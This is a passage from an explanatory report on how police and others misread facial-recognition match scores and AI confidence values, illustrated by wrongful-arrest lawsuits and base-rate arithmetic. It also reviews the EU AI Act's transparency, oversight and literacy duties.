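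| The system's overall accuracy (*Beyond Confidence Scores*) | Some of 272 participants | – | Decisions did not improve |
| The system's performance on similar cases (*Beyond Confidence Scores*) | Some of the same 272 | Decisions improved | Perceived understanding did not rise |
| A note on how to read an uncertainty band (Rollwagen and colleagues) | 16 hospital staff | – | Misreadings persisted; the note's own effect untested |
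| A warning that confidence values were too high or too low, with feedback in practice (Li and colleagues) | 252 online volunteers across both experiments | More people recognised the problem | Decisions did not improve |

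## Deployed systems and the law: who must be able to read the score

In the experiments, participants saw each number on a screen beside the output it belonged to. At work, the person who acts on the number may get it from an email or a colleague's remark. Lawsuits over police use of facial recognition show what can happen then, because they reveal warrants, notes and body-camera recordings from real investigations.

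### What a match score measures

When police have a picture of an unknown person, facial recognition software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template and compares it with the templates in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the closest faces. Some systems show the score as a percentage and others as a number from zero to 1,000, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Robert Dillon. People sometimes call the similarity score a confidence score, but a score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

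How much a high score proves depends on how many faces the software has searched. Suppose that pictures of two different people reach the threshold once in a million comparisons (an invented rate). At a passport gate, the software compares one traveller with one photograph, so somebody using a stolen passport has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. FACES, a police database in Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The expected number of false matches in one search is the number of images, $N$, times the false-match rate, $f$:

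$$N \times f = 38{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 38.5$$

If the man police want is in the database and his score reaches the threshold, he is one of about 39 people on the list. If he isn't in the database, everyone on the list is a false match. The same 93% could therefore be strong evidence at the gate and weak evidence in the search, because of the same base-rate effect that makes most of a factory's alarms false.

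A stricter threshold reduces false matches. At a rate of one in 100 million, the search would return 0.385 strangers on average, with a 32% chance of at least one. But the software would also miss more of the people it should find, especially in dark or blurred pictures. A larger database cancels the gain. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, has more than 60 billion images according to PPC Land, and searching them all at the stricter rate would produce 600 false matches. Real databases hold several pictures of many people, and error rates vary with image quality, so these figures show only how errors grow with the number of comparisons.

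Two University of Virginia researchers point out in Techdirt that vendors or agencies set such thresholds quietly, even though they shape when police act. The researchers describe the underlying problem as people treating probabilities as certainties. With face matching, it is already a mistake for an officer to read 93% as a probability.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity papers to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on one of the fake IDs, and the software returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* gives this account, based partly on her lawsuit. The software was Clearview AI's, and Fargo's police chief at the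 time said it had identified "a potential suspect with similar features". News reports of the case give no similarity score, threshold or number of candidates, so they don't show whether the Fargo detectives saw a score or how anyone interpreted it. They also don't show that the threshold was low, although the Techdirt article uses the case to illustrate the risk of a low threshold.

The detectives misunderstood which picture West Fargo had searched. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, the chief says they "assumed wrongly" that the search had included the banks' surveillance photographs. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents also stated that facial recognition had identified Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos. But a thief can put somebody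 else's photograph on a fake ID, as the chief explained, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card. An officer who thoroughly understood similarity scores could have made the same mistake.

The two sides disagree about what the detectives checked. The chief said Fargo took further investigative steps "independent of AI". According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps's lawyers say that no bank witness identified her, that no records placed her in North Dakota, and that she did not look like the woman in the footage. PPC Land reports that the Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. The city and the detective responded that facial recognition was one of several methods, and they deny presenting her as positively identified. They also acknowledge that Fargo had no written policy or in-house training on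 facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

Police arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she was in custody until around Christmas Eve. For part of her time in a Tennessee jail, she was also being held for unrelated probation violations. Her lawyer produced bank records that supported her claim that she was in Tennessee during the frauds, and the detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges. Fargo's interim police chief later told A&E Crime + Investigation that the investigation "could have been more complete". The mayor, quoted by KFGO, stressed that a court had found probable cause for the warrant.

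On this evidence, a garbled message and unfinished checks explain the arrest better than a misread score. Lipps's lawyers also claim that the West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If so, one officer treated the output as a lead while another took it much further. They may have differed in statistical knowledge, but they could just as easily have differed in caution or in whether they knew which picture had gone into the search.

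### "A 93% match"

Dillon's case does include a percentage. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to Dillon's lawyers, an officer photographed a computer screen playing the surveillance footage, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for a match to the face in the photographs. The investigating officer wrote in his notes that the search had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant passed along no other candidates, no other scores and no warning about the quality of the pictures. The investigating officer later put the same sentence in his request for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed.

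Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. He also told the officer on the phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. His lawyers say the warrant request included none of this.

The manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice was not independent confirmation, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and the other five were there because they resembled Dillon. An innocent lookalike will tend to be the best likeness in such a lineup, so the witness is likely to repeat the software's error. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and in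 more than half of them a witness chose the lookalike from a set of photographs.

It is still unclear whether the officer read 93% as a probability. As Dillon remembers the phone call, the officer said he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced, which suggests that he also relied on his own comparison of the images. He requested the lineup and the licence-plate search after receiving the score, so at first he apparently wanted more evidence. If he left the plate results out of the warrant, as the lawyers allege, that would be a different failing from misreading a number. The judge may have relied on the percentage more than he did, since she had less to compare it with, but the complaint contains no evidence of how she read it.

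A low score doesn't necessarily protect people. In 2015, an analyst in Jacksonville sent detectives a photograph of Willie Lynch as the likely seller in a drug case, although the algorithm had given the match low confidence, according to the ACLU.

### "100 percent" at a casino

The best record of an officer reasoning about a match percentage comes from Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, software at the Peppermill Casino matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had barred for sleeping there. Security guards told the responding police officer that it was a 100 percent match. The officer's body camera recorded what followed, and Killinger's lawyer quotes the recording with timestamps in *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025).

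Reports differ on the number. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer* gives 99.9%. The software may have shown that figure and the guards rounded it up, or the guards may have used "100 percent" to mean "definitely". Either way, Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* points out that no facial recognition algorithm can identify a person with complete certainty.

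Killinger showed a valid Nevada driving licence in his own name. The officer had both men's licences checked, and both were genuine. Instead of doubting the match, he suggested that a contact at the licensing office had given Killinger two identities. He told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger's account because the casino's "software is pretty cool" and because Killinger was acting suspiciously. The supervisor had already suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints.

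Yet the officer did not think a 100 percent match ruled out an error. He told Killinger that he might have a doppelganger, told another officer that "this poor guy might legitimately be somebody else", and said at the jail that he half believed Killinger. He seems to have given the match too much weight against the other evidence. Killinger weighed about 50 pounds more than the barred man, had blue eyes instead of hazel, and held a licence for large trucks. The officer saw that the special entries on the two licences differed.

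He gave two weak reasons for trusting the match. The first was that the computer had reached the same conclusion as his own brain. But software that searches for similar faces will pick out people who also look alike to a human, so his impression was hardly independent evidence. The second was that such systems had helped police catch homicide suspects. Past successes show that the software can find the right person, but not how often it picks the wrong one. A casino that compared 5,000 visitors a day with 1,000 barred people would make five million comparisons. At a false-match rate of one in a million, guards would get five false alarms a day. An officer who heard only about successful searches would never learn about these errors.

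This is good evidence of one kind of overestimation, overrating the system's accuracy. The quoted recordings are weaker evidence of the other kind, because nobody asked the officer what the percentage measured or how well he understood it. Misjudging the software was also not the only problem. Killinger had a pay stub in his car and a casino player's card in his pocket, and checking them would have taken minutes. Instead, he spent about 11 hours in custody, although fingerprints confirmed his identity while he was in jail.

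In a deposition in January 2026, the officer agreed that the arrest should never have happened and said that a match of this kind needed corroboration. He also testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. Reno had no policy on the technology. The officer has since had training and says he would now decide differently, though self-reports are weak evidence of understanding. The casino settled with Killinger. In March 2026, a judge let him add the city to his lawsuit but held that qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials, covered the officer for the arrest, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*.

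These cases cannot show how often police misread match scores. They became public because something went badly wrong, and an officer who reads a score correctly and drops the lead gives nobody a reason to sue. Much of the detail also comes from lawyers arguing for one side. The cases add to the experiments by showing that a number can lose its context before it reaches the person who acts on it, and that people with other evidence may find reasons to dismiss the number.

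### The case for training in probability

War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay by an American military pilot and a data engineer, argues that soldiers need training in probability before they use software that reports it. In its hypothetical example, a drone finds three men approaching a platoon, and the software gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile. One soldier might treat this as a coin toss and another as practically certain. The writers fear that untrained soldiers will either do whatever the software suggests or stop trusting it the first time a likely outcome doesn't happen. They propose basic classes in statistics and psychology, and specialists in each unit who can explain the software.

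The essay argues this without reporting data on how soldiers read such numbers or whether classes would help, but the difficulty it describes is real. If the score is calibrated, about 41 of every 100 groups scored at 59% are harmless, so the number may justify a closer look but hardly an attack. The essay explains the number less carefully, saying that the group will be "deemed hostile" 59 times out of 100. That describes a verdict on the group, whereas the soldier needs to know how often such groups are actually hostile.

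General lessons in probability might not have helped in Florida. An officer who had learnt to read 59% as 59 in 100 would probably make the mistake of reading a 93% match as 93 in 100. Training has to explain what the number on the screen measures.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific than the police policies in these cases, although it does not govern American police. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for identifying people in recorded footage. It separates the provider, typically the company that develops and sells a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

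Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and comprehensible instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could affect its accuracy and, where applicable, what deployers need to know to interpret the output. For face-matching software, the instructions should explain what the score measures and how poor pictures affect it.

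But under Article 13, this information goes to an organisation, and the person who acts on the score may never see it. In Europe, a police force that received a result from another force's system, as Fargo's did, might not even count as a deployer. Dillon's case suggests that written warnings can achieve little. The training materials for FACES stated that poor image quality affects the results, and Jacksonville Beach police had a written order that called FACES results "strictly investigative leads". The complaint doesn't establish that the search for Dillon used FACES, or that the officer had read the order.

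Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to the reader of the score. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- correctly interpret the output
- decide not to use the output, or override it

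For systems that identify people remotely, at least two competent and trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police work where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The check would probably catch careless errors, but two people comparing the same two faces could both accept a good lookalike.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also prohibits police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. The word "solely" is open to dispute, because a police force could cite a photo lineup as additional evidence. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana have addressed this problem by prohibiting arrests based only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo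 lineup.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including police facial recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had entered into force.

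Article 4, on AI literacy, covers a much wider range of systems. It would apply, for example, to a program that forecasts how many nurses a ward needs, even though such a program may well fall outside the high-risk list. The 2024 version, which took effect in February 2025, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, taking account of people's knowledge and training and how they will use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. The Omnibus negotiations reopened the article, so employers need to check the amended text rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

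### Information supplied or understanding shown

Neither version of Article 4 requires a test of what staff understand, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't expressly require one either. Article 13 mainly covers the information that the provider supplies. Article 26 requires competent people but doesn't set a minimum standard or specify how an employer should establish their competence.

Article 14 is the best argument for testing because it specifies a result, that people can interpret the output correctly. The technical documentation must also assess the measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A provider could hardly claim to comply with Article 14 if most trained officers thought a 93% score meant a 93% chance of having the right man. But a provider could equally argue that it has enabled people to interpret the score by explaining it well, whether or not they learnt anything. Regulators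 or courts will have to decide which reading is right.

Until they do, a provider may prefer to collect training certificates and signed statements that staff have read the manual. These show only that staff received the information. To test whether they understood it, someone would have to give officers a match score, ask what it means and what else they need to know before an arrest, and mark the answers.
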